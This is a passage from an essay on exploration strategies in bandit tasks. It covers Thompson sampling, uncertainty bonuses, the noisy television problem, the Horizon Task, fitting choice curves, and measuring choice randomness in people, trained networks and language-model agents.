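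Wang and colleagues add that this doesn't hold for choices among more than two options, so Thompson sampling is "not strictly a random exploration strategy" in general. If we add a second unfamiliar machine to the two-machine example and break ties at random, the agent pulls each unfamiliar machine 37.5% of the time and the known machine only 25% of the time, even though the known machine has the highest expected reward. The same thing can happen with two machines if the agent's belief is lopsided. Suppose the agent believes there is a 70% chance that the unfamiliar machine always pays 0.8 and a 30% chance that it always pays 0. Its expected payout is 0.56, below the known machine's 0.6, but Thompson sampling picks it 70% of the time.

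*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* gives an example that nearly tests directly whether an agent explores the actions it knows least about. One action has an average reward of about 0.6 after a thousand tries. Two others have an expected reward of about 0.4, but the agent has tried one of them a thousand times and the other only five. Thompson sampling almost never picks the well-tested inferior action, but it picks the barely tested one about 18% of the time. Epsilon-greedy picks the two equally often.

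Exploration can be both random and directed, as it is in Thompson sampling, because "random" describes how an agent produces its exploration and "directed" describes what the exploration depends on. An observer who treats the words as opposites and looks for a preference above 50% will see the Thompson sampler in the two-machine example as merely noisy, although it stops pulling as soon as there is nothing to learn. The observer could also make the opposite mistake with the agent that becomes erratic around anything unfamiliar, because with only two machines that agent also explores half of the time. Telling the two agents apart requires a third option. The distinction also matters to researchers who fit regressions to choice data, because a bonus and Thompson sampling change the fitted curves in different ways.

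Thompson sampling can count as directed and still assess information poorly. The tutorial describes a case with a "revealing action", in which exactly one of ten ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An eleventh action gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action, so using it once reveals the winner. Its reward is never more than 0.5, so it is never the best action and Thompson sampling never picks it. Instead, the agent tries the ordinary actions one at a time and misses 4.5 times on average before it finds the winner. An agent that starts with the revealing action loses only about 0.85 in total reward compared with knowing the winner from the start. The bonus agent also starts with an ordinary action, because it scores each of them 0.4 and the revealing action about 0.28. Both rules explore options that might turn out to be good, and those options don't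 always provide the most useful information.

### The noisy television

An agent can also seek out unpredictable observations without learning anything from them. Designers sometimes give an agent a bonus for surprise, measured as the difference between what it predicted and what it observed. Such an agent may stay in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next image and so keeps receiving the bonus. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

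The coin machine has the same effect. An agent that has learned the machine's average of 0.5 still mispredicts each payout by 0.5. If it adds the typical size of its errors to the expected reward, the coin machine scores 1.0, the same as the unfamiliar machine did with the uncertainty bonus. The unfamiliar machine becomes predictable after one pull, but the coin machine never does, so the agent keeps choosing it over the known machine and loses 1.0 in expected reward over ten pulls. Wang and colleagues' model of reward learning in the brain separates the spread of the payouts from uncertainty about their average. The estimate of the spread settles at a fixed level, while the uncertainty about the average shrinks with repeated observation.

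The surprise-seeking agent fails the criterion only because it keeps pulling when there is no way of getting an answer, so the first condition has to include that case. Without it, the agent would pass, because it doesn't pull a machine that it knows always pays 0.5, which wouldn't surprise it, and it follows the coin machine from side to side.

Pulling a coin machine isn't always a mistake, though, because the agent may not know what kind of machine it is. Suppose the bonus agent starts out believing that any average between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The coin machine then starts with a score of about 0.79. If wins and losses come out even, the score takes 22 pulls to fall to 0.6, and each of those pulls lowers the expected reward by 0.1. They are still directed exploration, because the agent is learning the machine's average. In the noisy television problem, the agent is still drawn to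 the machine after it has learned everything there is to learn.

What there is to learn also depends on the agent. Amin and colleagues cite four sources of prediction error listed by Burda and colleagues: too little training data, randomness in the environment, a model that cannot represent what is going on, and the way learning proceeds. Only the first is clearly a reason to observe more. If a machine pays 1 and 0 in strict alternation, an agent that can remember the last payout will soon predict the next one perfectly, but an agent with no memory of individual payouts cannot distinguish the machine from a coin machine. Before using a coin machine as a control, an experimenter should therefore check that the agent can tell it apart from a machine worth learning about.

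Measuring the change in the agent's beliefs avoids much of the problem. Amin and colleagues describe a method by Houthooft and colleagues that rewards an agent for actions that change its internal model of the environment. In the two-machine example, the first pull of the unfamiliar machine yields one bit of information and later pulls yield none, while a machine the agent knows to be a coin machine never yields any. Such an agent would ignore the television once it had recognised the static as random, but it would still accept a cost to read the serial number.

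### Whether a habit can be directed

A planner calculates the value of the information and acts on the result. A trained network might make the same choices without that calculation, and it is unclear whether its exploration would then have an aim or only appear to.

For the two machines, a habit can reproduce the planner's choices exactly. With N pulls left, trying the unfamiliar machine is worthwhile whenever the known machine pays less than N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 on the last pull, 0.67 with two left and 0.91 with ten. An agent that had memorised these thresholds could compare the known machine's payout with the right one and match the planner at every horizon and for every payout, without representing uncertainty. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* mentions a more general result, the Gittins index theorem, which covers many independent machines when later rewards count for progressively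 less. The agent can again choose optimally by comparing one number per machine, although these numbers are demanding to compute.

The best argument for requiring a representation of value is that a memorised list of actions is correct only for the problems it came from. Suppose only a quarter of the unfamiliar machines now pay 1, and the agent has been told so. With three pulls left, staying with the known machine earns 1.8, while trying an unfamiliar one earns 1.65 on average. The planner recalculates and tries the unfamiliar machine only when five or more pulls remain, but the agent with the memorised list still tries it with two left. An observer who varied only the horizon and the known machine's payout would never have seen a difference between the two agents. The same could happen after any finite set of tests, because the value of information depends on the odds, the stakes, the horizon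 and the available alternatives, and a habit can respond correctly to every combination tested and fail on the next. On this view, an agent aims at information only if the information's value produces the action, so the agent must represent that value.

The opposing argument is that requiring exact planning would exclude most human exploration, although psychologists use the term "directed" for human behaviour. In an example from Amin and colleagues with only two states and two actions, the number of situations the planner must consider quadruples with each step, so looking 25 steps ahead means considering about a thousand trillion. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* concludes that averaging over all possible futures is "surely beyond what any brain can perform", and that people and animals have to use heuristics. Wilson,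 Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, apply "directed" to a strategy that explicitly biases choices toward information, which a simple bonus can do.

Some evidence suggests that people use a simpler quantity than the value of information. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people explored tables that each held two decks of coloured cards, to learn which deck had more cards of a given colour. They earned nothing while exploring, but each correct answer in a later test earned $0.25. Their current uncertainty about a table predicted their choices better than the expected information gain from its next card did. Because they kept returning to tables that were hard to learn, they also tended to choose the ones they had already sampled more. On about a fifth of trials,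 when they knew very little about both tables on offer, they preferred the better-known one. This preference made their decisions faster and didn't impair learning. The comparison uses an idealised learner who saw the same cards to estimate people's uncertainty, and it includes only strategies that look one card ahead, so it doesn't rule out a more elaborate calculation. Either way, people's choices plainly depended on what they did not know.

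Trained agents give another reason to count habits as directed exploration. If a network pulls unfamiliar slot machines because such pulls led to more reward in training, the habit exists because the information was useful, even if the network doesn't calculate the information's value when it chooses.

The argument for representation shows that a narrow habit is fragile, but it doesn't show that directed exploration requires representation. A planner with the wrong odds in its model would also try the unfamiliar machine too often, and a longer list that included the odds would get it right. The uncertainty bonus is a standard example of directed exploration, yet an agent that uses it represents only how uncertain it is, not what an answer would be worth. So it seems reasonable to count a trained habit as directed if it meets the three conditions, while specifying the range of situations in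 which it meets them.

The claim that an agent weighs the value of information is stronger and needs evidence from situations outside its training. If an agent trained only on machines with even odds, then learned that the odds were one in four and stopped trying the machines when fewer than five pulls were left, a memorised list would be a poor explanation of its behaviour.

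## Separating the two by fitting choice curves

Psychologists who study exploration have to infer the rule behind a person's choices because they can't observe it directly, just as an observer can't read a rule off a trained network's weights. They vary how good each option looks and record how often people choose it. This gives a choice curve, which plots the probability of choosing an option against the difference in reward between the options. A preference for information shifts the curve sideways, while noise flattens it.

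Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines and knows less about one of them, so pulling that one is more informative. The agent picks the informative machine with probability

P(informative) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d + A)/s))

Here d is how many points better the informative machine looks, A is an information bonus measured in points, and s is the scale of the noise. This is the softmax rule with a bonus added and s as the temperature. The table compares an agent with no bonus and a noise scale of 8 points with two variants, one with a bonus of 8 points and one with the scale doubled to 16.

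| The informative machine looks | No bonus, scale 8 | Bonus of 8, scale 8 | No bonus, scale 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points worse | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| 8 points worse | 27% | 50% | 38% |
| Equal | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 8 points better | 73% | 88% | 62% |
| 16 points better | 88% | 95% | 73% |

When the informative machine looks worse, the bonus and the extra noise both make the agent choose it more often, and at 16 points worse they raise the rate by the same amount. When it looks 8 points better, the bonus raises the rate from 73% to 88%, but the extra noise lowers it to 62%. So an experimenter who wants to explain why an agent chooses the informative machine when it looks worse also needs to record how often the agent chooses it when it looks better.

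The logarithm of the odds, log[P/(1 − P)], equals (d + A)/s, which is a straight line in d. Its slope is 1/s, and it crosses zero at d = −A, where the agent is indifferent between the machines. An experiment must use at least two values of d to separate A from s.

In the two-machine example, an experimenter can draw the curve by changing what the known machine pays. The planner's switching point rises from 0.5 with one pull left to 0.91 with ten, so its bonus grows from 0 to 0.41. Its switching point for the coin machine stays at 0.5. An agent that applies softmax to immediate reward has a gentle curve centred on 0.5 in all these cases. The Thompson sampler is harder to classify this way, because it pulls the unfamiliar machine half of the time whether the known one pays 0.1 or 0.9. A logistic fit to this flat line would imply unlimited noise, yet the same agent switches sharply at 0.5 when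 offered the coin machine.

### The Horizon Task

Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon Task to measure the shift and the flattening separately in people. Participants play many short games, each with a new pair of slot machines. In the version described in *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, one machine gives 40 or 60 points on average, and the other's average is 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points higher or lower. Individual rewards vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points. Participants know that one machine is better but not which.

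The experimenter dictates the first four pulls. In the [1 3] condition, the participant pulls one machine once and the other three times, so the machine pulled once is more informative. In the [2 2] condition, the participant pulls each machine twice, so neither is more informative. The participant then makes either one or six free choices, and can see from the start how long the game will be.

The forced pulls are needed because people learn only about the machines they choose, and they prefer machines that pay well. Someone who has chosen freely for eight pulls may have pulled the better machine seven times and the worse one once. If they now pull the worse one, they are choosing both the lower reward and the greater uncertainty, and nobody can tell which attracted them. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*,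 plotted the correlation between which machine was better and which had more pulls. It was about zero at the first free choice and quickly became positive. Researchers therefore base most of their analysis on the first free choice and treat later ones with caution.

The fitted formula also includes a side bias B, for people who favour the left-hand machine. Unlike the information bonus A, it applies to the left-hand machine whether or not that machine is the informative one. For example, if A and B are both 4 points, the scale is 8 and the machines look equally good, a person picks the left-hand machine 73% of the time when it is informative and 50% when it isn't. With a side bias of 8 and no information bonus, the rate would be 73% in both cases.

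The games with one free choice serve as a baseline. Participants can't use what they learn from that choice, so an information bonus there may only reflect a liking for unfamiliar things. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing these games with the six-choice games controls for people's attitudes to ambiguity and their general variability. The measure of exploration is therefore how much the bonus and the noise change between one free choice and six. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* calls this expected dependence on the horizon a key insight in identifying the two strategies.

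Both quantities increase. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, which tested 46 people, the average increase in the bonus was 6.5 times its standard error. The average increase in the noise was 7.7 times its standard error in the [1 3] condition and 5.8 times in the [2 2] condition. Participants took about 0.7 seconds over the first free choice but about 0.4 seconds over most forced pulls, which suggests that they decided when the analysis assumes they did.

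The larger bonus is good evidence of directed exploration, because people favoured the less-known machine more when they had more chances to use what they learned. The extra noise is harder to interpret, because it increases with the horizon but isn't directed at gaining information. In the [2 2] condition, one more observation of either machine is worth the same, so a person who picks the worse-looking one gives up reward without getting better information.

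The comparison also misses some directed agents. The uncertainty-bonus agent from the two-machine example has the same bonus at every horizon, so the difference between horizons would be zero. An experimenter should therefore report the bonus at each horizon as well as the difference.

### Gershman's regression

A shift or a flatter curve can also follow the agent's uncertainty from one pull to the next. Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, used this to distinguish two families of algorithms by how uncertainty affects their choices. The regression that came out of this work gives the probability of choosing option 1 as

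P(option 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. The terms come from a model of what the person believes after each payout, with estimated averages Q₁ and Q₂ and uncertainties (posterior standard deviations) σ₁ and σ₂:

- V = Q₁ − Q₂ is the value difference. An agent whose noise ignores uncertainty has only w₁ above zero.
- RU = σ₁ − σ₂ is the relative uncertainty. An uncertainty bonus makes w₂ positive and shifts the curve towards the less-known option.
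- TU = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) is the total uncertainty. Thompson sampling makes w₃ positive, because choices depend less on V when TU is large, which flattens the curve.

A pure Thompson sampler with Gaussian beliefs has w₃ = 1 and all other weights equal to zero, which gives the choice formula stated earlier. This counts as random exploration in the regression, but a positive w₃ can't distinguish a Thompson sampler from the agent that becomes erratic around anything unfamiliar.

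To vary RU and TU separately, Gershman and Tzovaras labelled each option safe or risky. A safe option pays the same amount on every pull of a ten-pull game, while a risky option's payouts vary with a standard deviation of 4. Before the first pull, a person is equally uncertain about both options' average payouts, with a standard deviation of 10. One pull reduces this to zero for a safe option but only to 3.7 for a risky one. When a risky option is paired with a safe one, swapping their sides therefore reverses the sign of RU. Replacing two safe options with two risky ones raises TU but keeps the two options equally uncertain.

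They tested 116 people on 30 games each. Swapping the risky and safe options shifted the curve (p < 0.001) without clearly changing its slope (p = 0.08). Using two risky options instead of two safe ones flattened the curve (p < 0.001) without a detectable shift (p = 0.25). They also compared versions of the regression by the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and for which lower values are better. Adding relative uncertainty to the value difference lowered the criterion from 13,493 to 12,874, and adding V/TU as well lowered it to 12,689.

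Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, repeated the task with 31 people in a brain scanner. The shift was clear, but the flattening was weak (p = 0.07), which they attribute to the small sample. The fitted weights were 0.166 for V, 0.175 for RU and 0.005 for V/TU, all significantly above zero. The weights for V and RU are nearly equal, so an extra point of uncertainty raised the chance of choosing an option about as much as an extra point of expected reward. Suppose a risky option looks 2 points worse than a safe one, and the person has tried each once. If the risky option's uncertainty is 3.7, these weights predict that the person picks it 62% of the time, compared with 37% without the RU term.

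The weight for V/TU gives much less support to Thompson sampling. When V and TU are both 5 points, the V term contributes 0.83 to the sum and the V/TU term contributes 0.005. The two contributions become equal only when TU falls to about 0.03 points, which in this task means that both options are safe and the person has tried both. Taken at face value, the fitted V/TU term distinguishes complete certainty from any uncertainty but hardly responds to how much uncertainty there is.

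The labels create another problem, because some people like gambling. A person who enjoys variable payouts will favour the risky option even on the last pull, when information is no longer useful, and this shifts the curve just as information seeking would. The trial-by-trial regression helps distinguish the two motives, since RU shrinks as the person learns about the risky option while its payouts stay just as variable. An experimenter could separate them further by adding a constant preference for risky options to the formula.

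### Habits that look like a bonus

Any habit that correlates with uncertainty can produce a false information bonus. An agent that tends to repeat its last choice keeps pulling the same machine and so comes to know it better. If the regression has no term for repetition, the agent will seem to avoid uncertainty. An agent that tends to alternate will seem to seek uncertainty, because it usually knows less about the machine it didn't just pull.

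Forced pulls reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the [1 3] condition, if the order of the pulls is random, the fourth pull is of the well-known machine three times out of four. Suppose an agent has no interest in information but switches away from the last machine 70% of the time when the machines look equally good. It will pick the informative machine 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. With a scale of 8, a fit would give an information bonus of 3.2 points.

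One remedy is to arrange the forced pulls so that each machine comes last equally often. Another is to add the last choice to the regression as a separate term. Comparing horizons also removes any habit that is equally strong in short and long games, since the forced pulls are the same in both. It wouldn't remove a habit that an agent learned only for long games, such as starting each one with the machine it had pulled least.

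### Getting the learning wrong

The experimenter calculates V, RU and TU by assuming how the person or agent learns. Gershman and Tzovaras assume a Bayesian learner that starts off knowing the true spread of rewards and updates perfectly. If the person or agent learns differently, the difference can bias the exploration weights.

Optimism about unfamiliar machines, for example, can look like information seeking. Suppose an agent expects 60 points from any new machine and gives that expectation the same weight as one pull. In a [1 3] game where both machines have averaged 50, it estimates (60 + 50)/2 = 55 for the machine pulled once and (60 + 3 × 50)/4 = 52.5 for the machine pulled three times, a difference of 2.5 points in favor of the less-known machine. An experimenter who assumed that the agent expected 50 would report an information bonus of 2.5, although the agent is only choosing the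 machine it expects to give more points.

Zajkowski and colleagues had this problem when they estimated each participant's initial expectation along with the bonus. Raising one and lowering the other had little effect on the predicted choices. They suggest that more forced pulls would help, because the initial expectation matters less as evidence accumulates. Their participants also relied more on initial expectations and recent payouts than an ideal learner would. The task didn't keep the forced outcomes on screen, so participants had to remember them.

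Poor learning can also look like random exploration. Suppose an agent pulls two risky machines once each and then always chooses the one that paid more. If their true averages differ by 4 points and each payout has a standard deviation of 4, it picks the better machine only 76% of the time. With two safe machines, it picks the better one every time. Its choice curve is therefore flatter for the risky pair when plotted against the true averages, even though it chooses without noise. Researchers using the Horizon Task avoid this mistake by plotting choices against the averages the agent saw. Gershman and Tzovaras raise a related worry, that people may learn less well from two risky options, and for this reason they put particular weight on the model comparison.

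Even when the curve is fitted with the right beliefs, its flatness can have several causes. An agent that responds to half the difference in reward, with a noise scale of 8, behaves the same as one that responds to the full difference with a noise scale of 16. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions* uses a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for choosing. In this model, a weaker reward signal, more noise or a lower threshold can flatten the curve in the same way. Response times can distinguish a change in the threshold from a change in the signal-to-noise ratio, and with a longer horizon it was mostly the ratio that fell. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* instead attributes reduced random exploration in older adults to the threshold. The fitted noise may therefore be a consistent but weak response to reward. Repeating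 identical games would show how much of the variability is chance.

### Checking that the parameters can be recovered

Before interpreting a fitted bonus, an experimenter can run a check called parameter recovery, which means simulating agents with a known bonus and noise scale on the same games and fitting the formula to their choices. If the fits don't return the original values, the task can't measure them, however well the formula matches real choices. The experimenter can also simulate an agent that has no bonus but a strong tendency to alternate, to see whether the formula still fits a bonus to its choices.

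A task can have enough games to compare groups but too few to classify a single person. The study of older adults used 128 test games, which gives 32 for each combination of horizon and information condition if they divide equally. Suppose the true bonus is zero, the true scale is 8, and the informative machine looks 8 points better in half the games and 8 points worse in the rest. By a rough calculation, the estimate of one person's bonus then has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the estimated change in bonus between horizons has one of about 4.5. The estimated scale could easily fall anywhere from 6 to 13. Averaging over 25 people reduces the standard error of the change to about 0.9 points.

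More games reduce these errors, but they won't separate a weak reward signal from noise, because both predict the same choices. They also won't separate optimism from a bonus if every game has the same pattern of forced pulls. To separate two explanations, the experimenter has to vary something that affects only one of them, such as the number of forced pulls.

If the parameters agree across tasks, they are less likely to be artefacts of one design. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* reports that exploration can be measured this way across several bandit tasks, though it found no link with personality or psychiatric assessments.

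### Changing one kind of exploration and not the other

Defenders of the two-parameter description can point to interventions and traits that affect only one parameter. If the bonus and the noise both measured a single tendency to explore, changing one should usually change the other.

Zajkowski and colleagues tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to alter activity in a small area of the brain. They targeted the right frontopolar cortex, an area behind the forehead that earlier studies had linked to exploration. Some of those studies defined exploration as choosing the more informative option and others as choosing the lower-value one, and these two kinds of choice are hard to tell apart when people choose freely. Twenty-five people played the Horizon Task both after inhibitory stimulation of this area and after stimulation of a control site at the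 top of the head.

Inhibiting the frontopolar cortex with stimulation made people choose the informative machine less often when they had six free choices, but not when they had one. In the six-choice games, the fitted bonus for information fell by about 4.8 points, and 99% of posterior samples showed a reduction. The fitted noise, which measures randomness in choices, did not change consistently in any condition.

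The sample was small, and the choice rates gave only moderate evidence that stimulation affected how informative choices changed with horizon (p = 0.036). The corresponding test for random exploration gave p = 0.28, which can't rule out a small effect. Optimism is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single bonus. The difference between the long-game and short-game bonuses fell by about 3.1 points, and this fall was unrelated to changes in the estimated initial expectation, though the evidence for the fall itself was weaker, at 94% of samples.

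*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports another such separation; temporal discounting is the tendency to value later rewards less. Tomov and colleagues found that activity in a nearby frontal region followed relative but not total uncertainty, and predicted variation in directed but not random exploration. They examined a location chosen from an earlier study because the effect there didn't survive correction in the whole-brain search. The separation isn't complete, though, since Gershman and Tzovaras found that variation in one dopamine-related gene was associated with both kinds of exploration.

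These results suggest that the bonus and the noise reflect partly separate processes in people. They don't show that a bonus fitted to a trained network reflects a similar process, because the network may have learned a different rule.

### What changes when the subject is a network

An experimenter can often read a network's action probabilities directly, which removes the sampling error in choice rates. If a network gives the informative machine a probability of 27% when it looks 8 points worse and 73% when it looks 8 points better, the two log-odds are −1 and 1, so the scale is 8 and the bonus is zero. If the log-odds from further games don't fall on the same line, the formula omits something that affects the network's choices, such as the order of the payouts. With people, an experimenter could mistake this mismatch for chance.

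The experimenter also decides how the network turns its probabilities into actions. Under greedy testing, where the network always takes its most probable action, the curve becomes a step. The experimenter then can't estimate the noise scale and can only place the bonus between two tested reward differences. If the network picks the informative machine when it looks 4 points worse but not when it looks 8 points worse, the bonus is between 4 and 8. Testing more reward differences close to the switching point narrows the range.

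Forced pulls may be unfamiliar to a network trained only on the results of its own choices. In training, a good network would rarely have pulled a machine three times after it had paid badly, so its response to such a history may be a poor guide to how it normally explores. The experimenter can include forced pulls in training or use only histories that the network sometimes produces on its own.

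People can see how long a game will last, but a network needs an input that gives the horizon (the number of pulls left), and it must have trained on games of different lengths. If every training game had ten pulls, the network can tell how many remain only from the step count, so early and late choices differ in evidence as well as horizon. Forced pulls of a third machine with a known payout can avoid this, because they use up steps without adding evidence about the other two.

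The assumed learner's initial expectations should come from the network's training tasks. If machines averaged 60 points in training but average 50 in the test, a network that learned its training tasks well could show the same false bonus as the optimistic agent above. The experimenter can calculate what an ideal learner would expect after that training, though the network may not have learned perfectly. If the network does the same amount of computation for every choice, response times can't help distinguish a weak signal from a noisy one, so the two are harder to tell apart than in people.

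A single network also counts as only one subject. Researchers can measure its bonus very precisely from ten thousand games, but a claim about a training method requires several networks trained from different random starting points, with the uncertainty in the estimate calculated across networks instead of games. The same applies when researchers fit value and uncertainty terms to the choices of language models, which can also depend on prompt wording.

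## Repeating the same situation to measure randomness

A fitted noise scale measures how poorly a formula predicts an agent's choices, so it includes the effects of any rule the formula omits. Suppose an agent pulls the unfamiliar machine in 27 of 100 games. It may have a 27% chance of doing so in every game, like the softmax agent, or it may read the machine's serial number and pull whenever the last two digits are below 27. If serial numbers are random, both kinds of agent have the same choice curve and the same fitted noise.

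In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that quite different rules can produce choices that are fitted as noise. They simulated standard bandit algorithms and fitted the choices with a softmax rule that included terms for uncertainty and for repeating the last choice. The fit showed noise in Thompson sampling's choices, and more noise in epsilon-greedy's choices as ε increased. Of the two, only Thompson sampling responds to uncertainty, but the noise term alone doesn't show this.

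The experimenter can get further by giving the agent exactly the same choice twice. Suppose the agent picks a machine with probability p, independently each time. It picks the machine the first time and not the second with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so

P(the two choices disagree) = 2p(1 − p)

The choices disagree most often, 50% of the time, when p is 50%. A fixed rule makes p either 0% or 100%, so the choices never disagree. With ten pulls left in the two-machine example, the first pulls disagree at these rates.

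| Agent | Pulls the unfamiliar machine | Two repetitions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 5% | 9.5% |
| Softmax (τ = 0.1) | 27% | 39% |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed sweep | 100% | 0% |
| Uncertainty bonus (θ = 1) | 100% | 0% |
| Planner | 100% | 0% |

The agent that reads serial numbers also has a disagreement rate of zero, because the number is the same both times. Many agents will fall somewhere in between, with a different p in each situation. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities and Var(p) is their variance, then

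average disagreement = 2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2Var(p)

If an agent pulls the unfamiliar machine 5% of the time in half of its games and 49% of the time in the others, it averages 27%. When each game is repeated, its two choices differ only 30% of the time, instead of the 39% expected if the probability were 27% in every game. The shortfall shows that something about the games affects the choice, even if the experimenter doesn't know what. Known influences, such as the difference in payouts, also produce a shortfall, so the experimenter should calculate the expected disagreement separately for each known condition.

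The measured randomness also depends on which random draws change between repetitions. The agent with parameter noise described earlier pulls the worse-looking machine throughout 16% of episodes and never in the rest, so two repetitions within the same episode always agree, but two from different episodes disagree 27% of the time.

### Hidden repeats in people

Psychologists have long measured inconsistency by giving people the same choice more than once. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that people reversed about 25% of their choices between options of similar expected value when they faced them again. If the choices were independent, this would mean picking the less favoured option about 15% of the time. But people also change their minds for reasons other than noise. For example, they tend to become more cautious as they repeat risky choices.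 An analysis that allowed for this still found that about one in seven repeated choices was inconsistent.

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, applied the test to exploration. They repeated games in the Horizon Task without telling the participants. Each repeat came several minutes after the original, with the same forced pulls and payouts. They tested 80 people and excluded 15 who were not clearly better than chance at finding the better machine by the end of the long games. Including these 15 didn't change the main results. The remaining 65 played an average of 65 repeated pairs.

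The participants' first free choices disagreed more often in long games than in short ones. In both, the disagreement rate was well above zero but below 2p(1 − p), which Wang and Wilson calculated separately for each payout difference and information condition. So their choices were partly random and partly driven by something in the games that the usual formula leaves out.

Wang and Wilson estimated the size of each part by fitting a model with two noise terms, one that stays the same when a game repeats and one that changes. The term that stays the same, which they call deterministic noise, accounted for 14% of the noise variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. They describe this as a lower bound on the deterministic share, and the other 86% as an upper bound on the random share, because their model counts any deterministic influence that differs between the two repetitions as random.

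The 14% is an estimate, and the true bound could be nearer 5%. However, the fitting method probably underestimates the deterministic share. When Wang and Wilson fitted simulated choices, they recovered a scale for the deterministic noise that was about 32% too small, probably because each pair of games contains two draws of the random noise but only one of the deterministic noise. A rough calculation suggests that correcting for this would raise the deterministic share to about 26%.

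The participants may also have followed fixed rules that depended on things the repetition didn't hold constant. Wang and Wilson mention where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting, and strategies that extend across games. For example, someone who alternates between left and right from one game to the next will choose differently in the two versions of a game whenever the second comes an odd number of games after the first. Memory could bias the result either way. A participant who recognised a game might repeat the earlier choice and look too consistent, or try the other machine and look too random.

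Both kinds of noise grew by similar proportions with the horizon. Wang and Wilson suggest that people may respond less strongly to reward in long games, which looks the same as more noise. If the weight on reward halves and everything else stays the same, the fitted information bonus doubles along with both noise scales. Part of the larger bonus in long games could therefore come from a weaker response to reward, although this can't make a zero bonus positive.

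### Looking for the missing rule

Another approach is to search for rules that the usual logistic formula leaves out. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combined Horizon Task data from 1,392 people and 169,376 games, then trained several kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice. If people's choices vary more in long games because they follow rules too complex for the formula, the networks should learn some of those rules and predict long-game choices nearly as well as short-game ones.

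The table shows how often each method correctly predicted choices it had not been fitted to. The network figures are averages across network types.

| Data used | Formula, short games | Formula, long games | Networks, short games | Networks, long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pooled | 80.7% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Each person distinguished | 79.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| First game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 75.3% |

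Networks given each player's identity predicted choices about two percentage points better than the formula in both short and long games. They captured some structure that the formula missed, but it accounted for almost none of the difference between the horizons, which was still 6 points. In the first-game comparison, however, the difference shrank from 11.3 points to 7.5. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks recovered some structure in the long-game choices, but in that comparison the networks did worse than the formula at both horizons, perhaps because they had only one game per person to learn from.

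Luo and colleagues also let some networks carry over information from earlier games, which addresses one weakness of hidden repeats. Long-game choices were still 5.4 points less predictable. But these networks received only the forced pulls from earlier games, so they couldn't have detected a habit of switching sides after each free choice. None of the networks could use factors the researchers hadn't measured, such as attention or boredom.

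A network can also fail to learn a rule even when its input contains everything needed. Suppose a person chooses the left-hand machine whenever the forced payouts add up to an odd number. A network trained on about a hundred of that person's games might never learn the rule, but hidden repeats would show that the person always makes the same choice in the same situation, without anyone having to guess the rule. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title, and Luo and colleagues say that the remaining difference does not by itself establish irreducible randomness.

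### Copying an agent's state

An experimenter can return an artificial agent to exactly the same state, which is impossible with a person. The agent's next choice depends on its weights, its current input, its memory and any random numbers it draws. A recurrent network's memory is its hidden state, while a language model agent's is the text in its context, plus any notes or files it can read. The experimenter saves the weights, input and memory just before a choice, then runs the agent from that point many times with new random seeds. The agent can't recognise the situation or learn from an earlier repetition, because nothing carries over between runs.

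If the network gives a probability for each action, the experimenter can put those probabilities directly into the formula. This doesn't work when a language model writes out its reasoning before choosing, because the probability of the final choice depends on all the reasoning it might have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by keeping the reasoning up to a chosen sentence and regenerating the rest, typically 100 times.

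The same method can show where the randomness enters. Suppose a language model is run 100 times from the start of its reasoning and pulls the unfamiliar machine in 27 of those runs. In one run, it writes that the unfamiliar machine might pay out for the rest of the game. When the model is run 100 times from just after that sentence, it pulls the unfamiliar machine 95 times. Most of the randomness in that choice therefore came earlier, in whether the model would write this sentence or something like it. If the rate had stayed at 27% until the final answer, the randomness would lie in the answer itself.

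A few runs aren't enough to detect occasional exploration. An agent that pulls a machine 5% of the time will make the same choice in all five runs about 77% of the time. Even if the agent makes the same choice in 100 runs, the other choice could still have a probability of up to about 3%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 language models five times on each of a set of practical tasks and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. This equals one minus twice the disagreement rate, so it ranges from 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time to 1 for one that always succeeds or always fails. But with only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Counting how many of the ten pairs of runs disagree avoids this bias.

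The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the same choice. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to use similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. The order matters for exploration because an agent that tries an option earlier has more chances to use what it learns. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the tools an agent calls from the arguments it gives them. If the agent uses the same tool to pull every machine, its exploration shows up only in the arguments.

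### Removing the sampling noise

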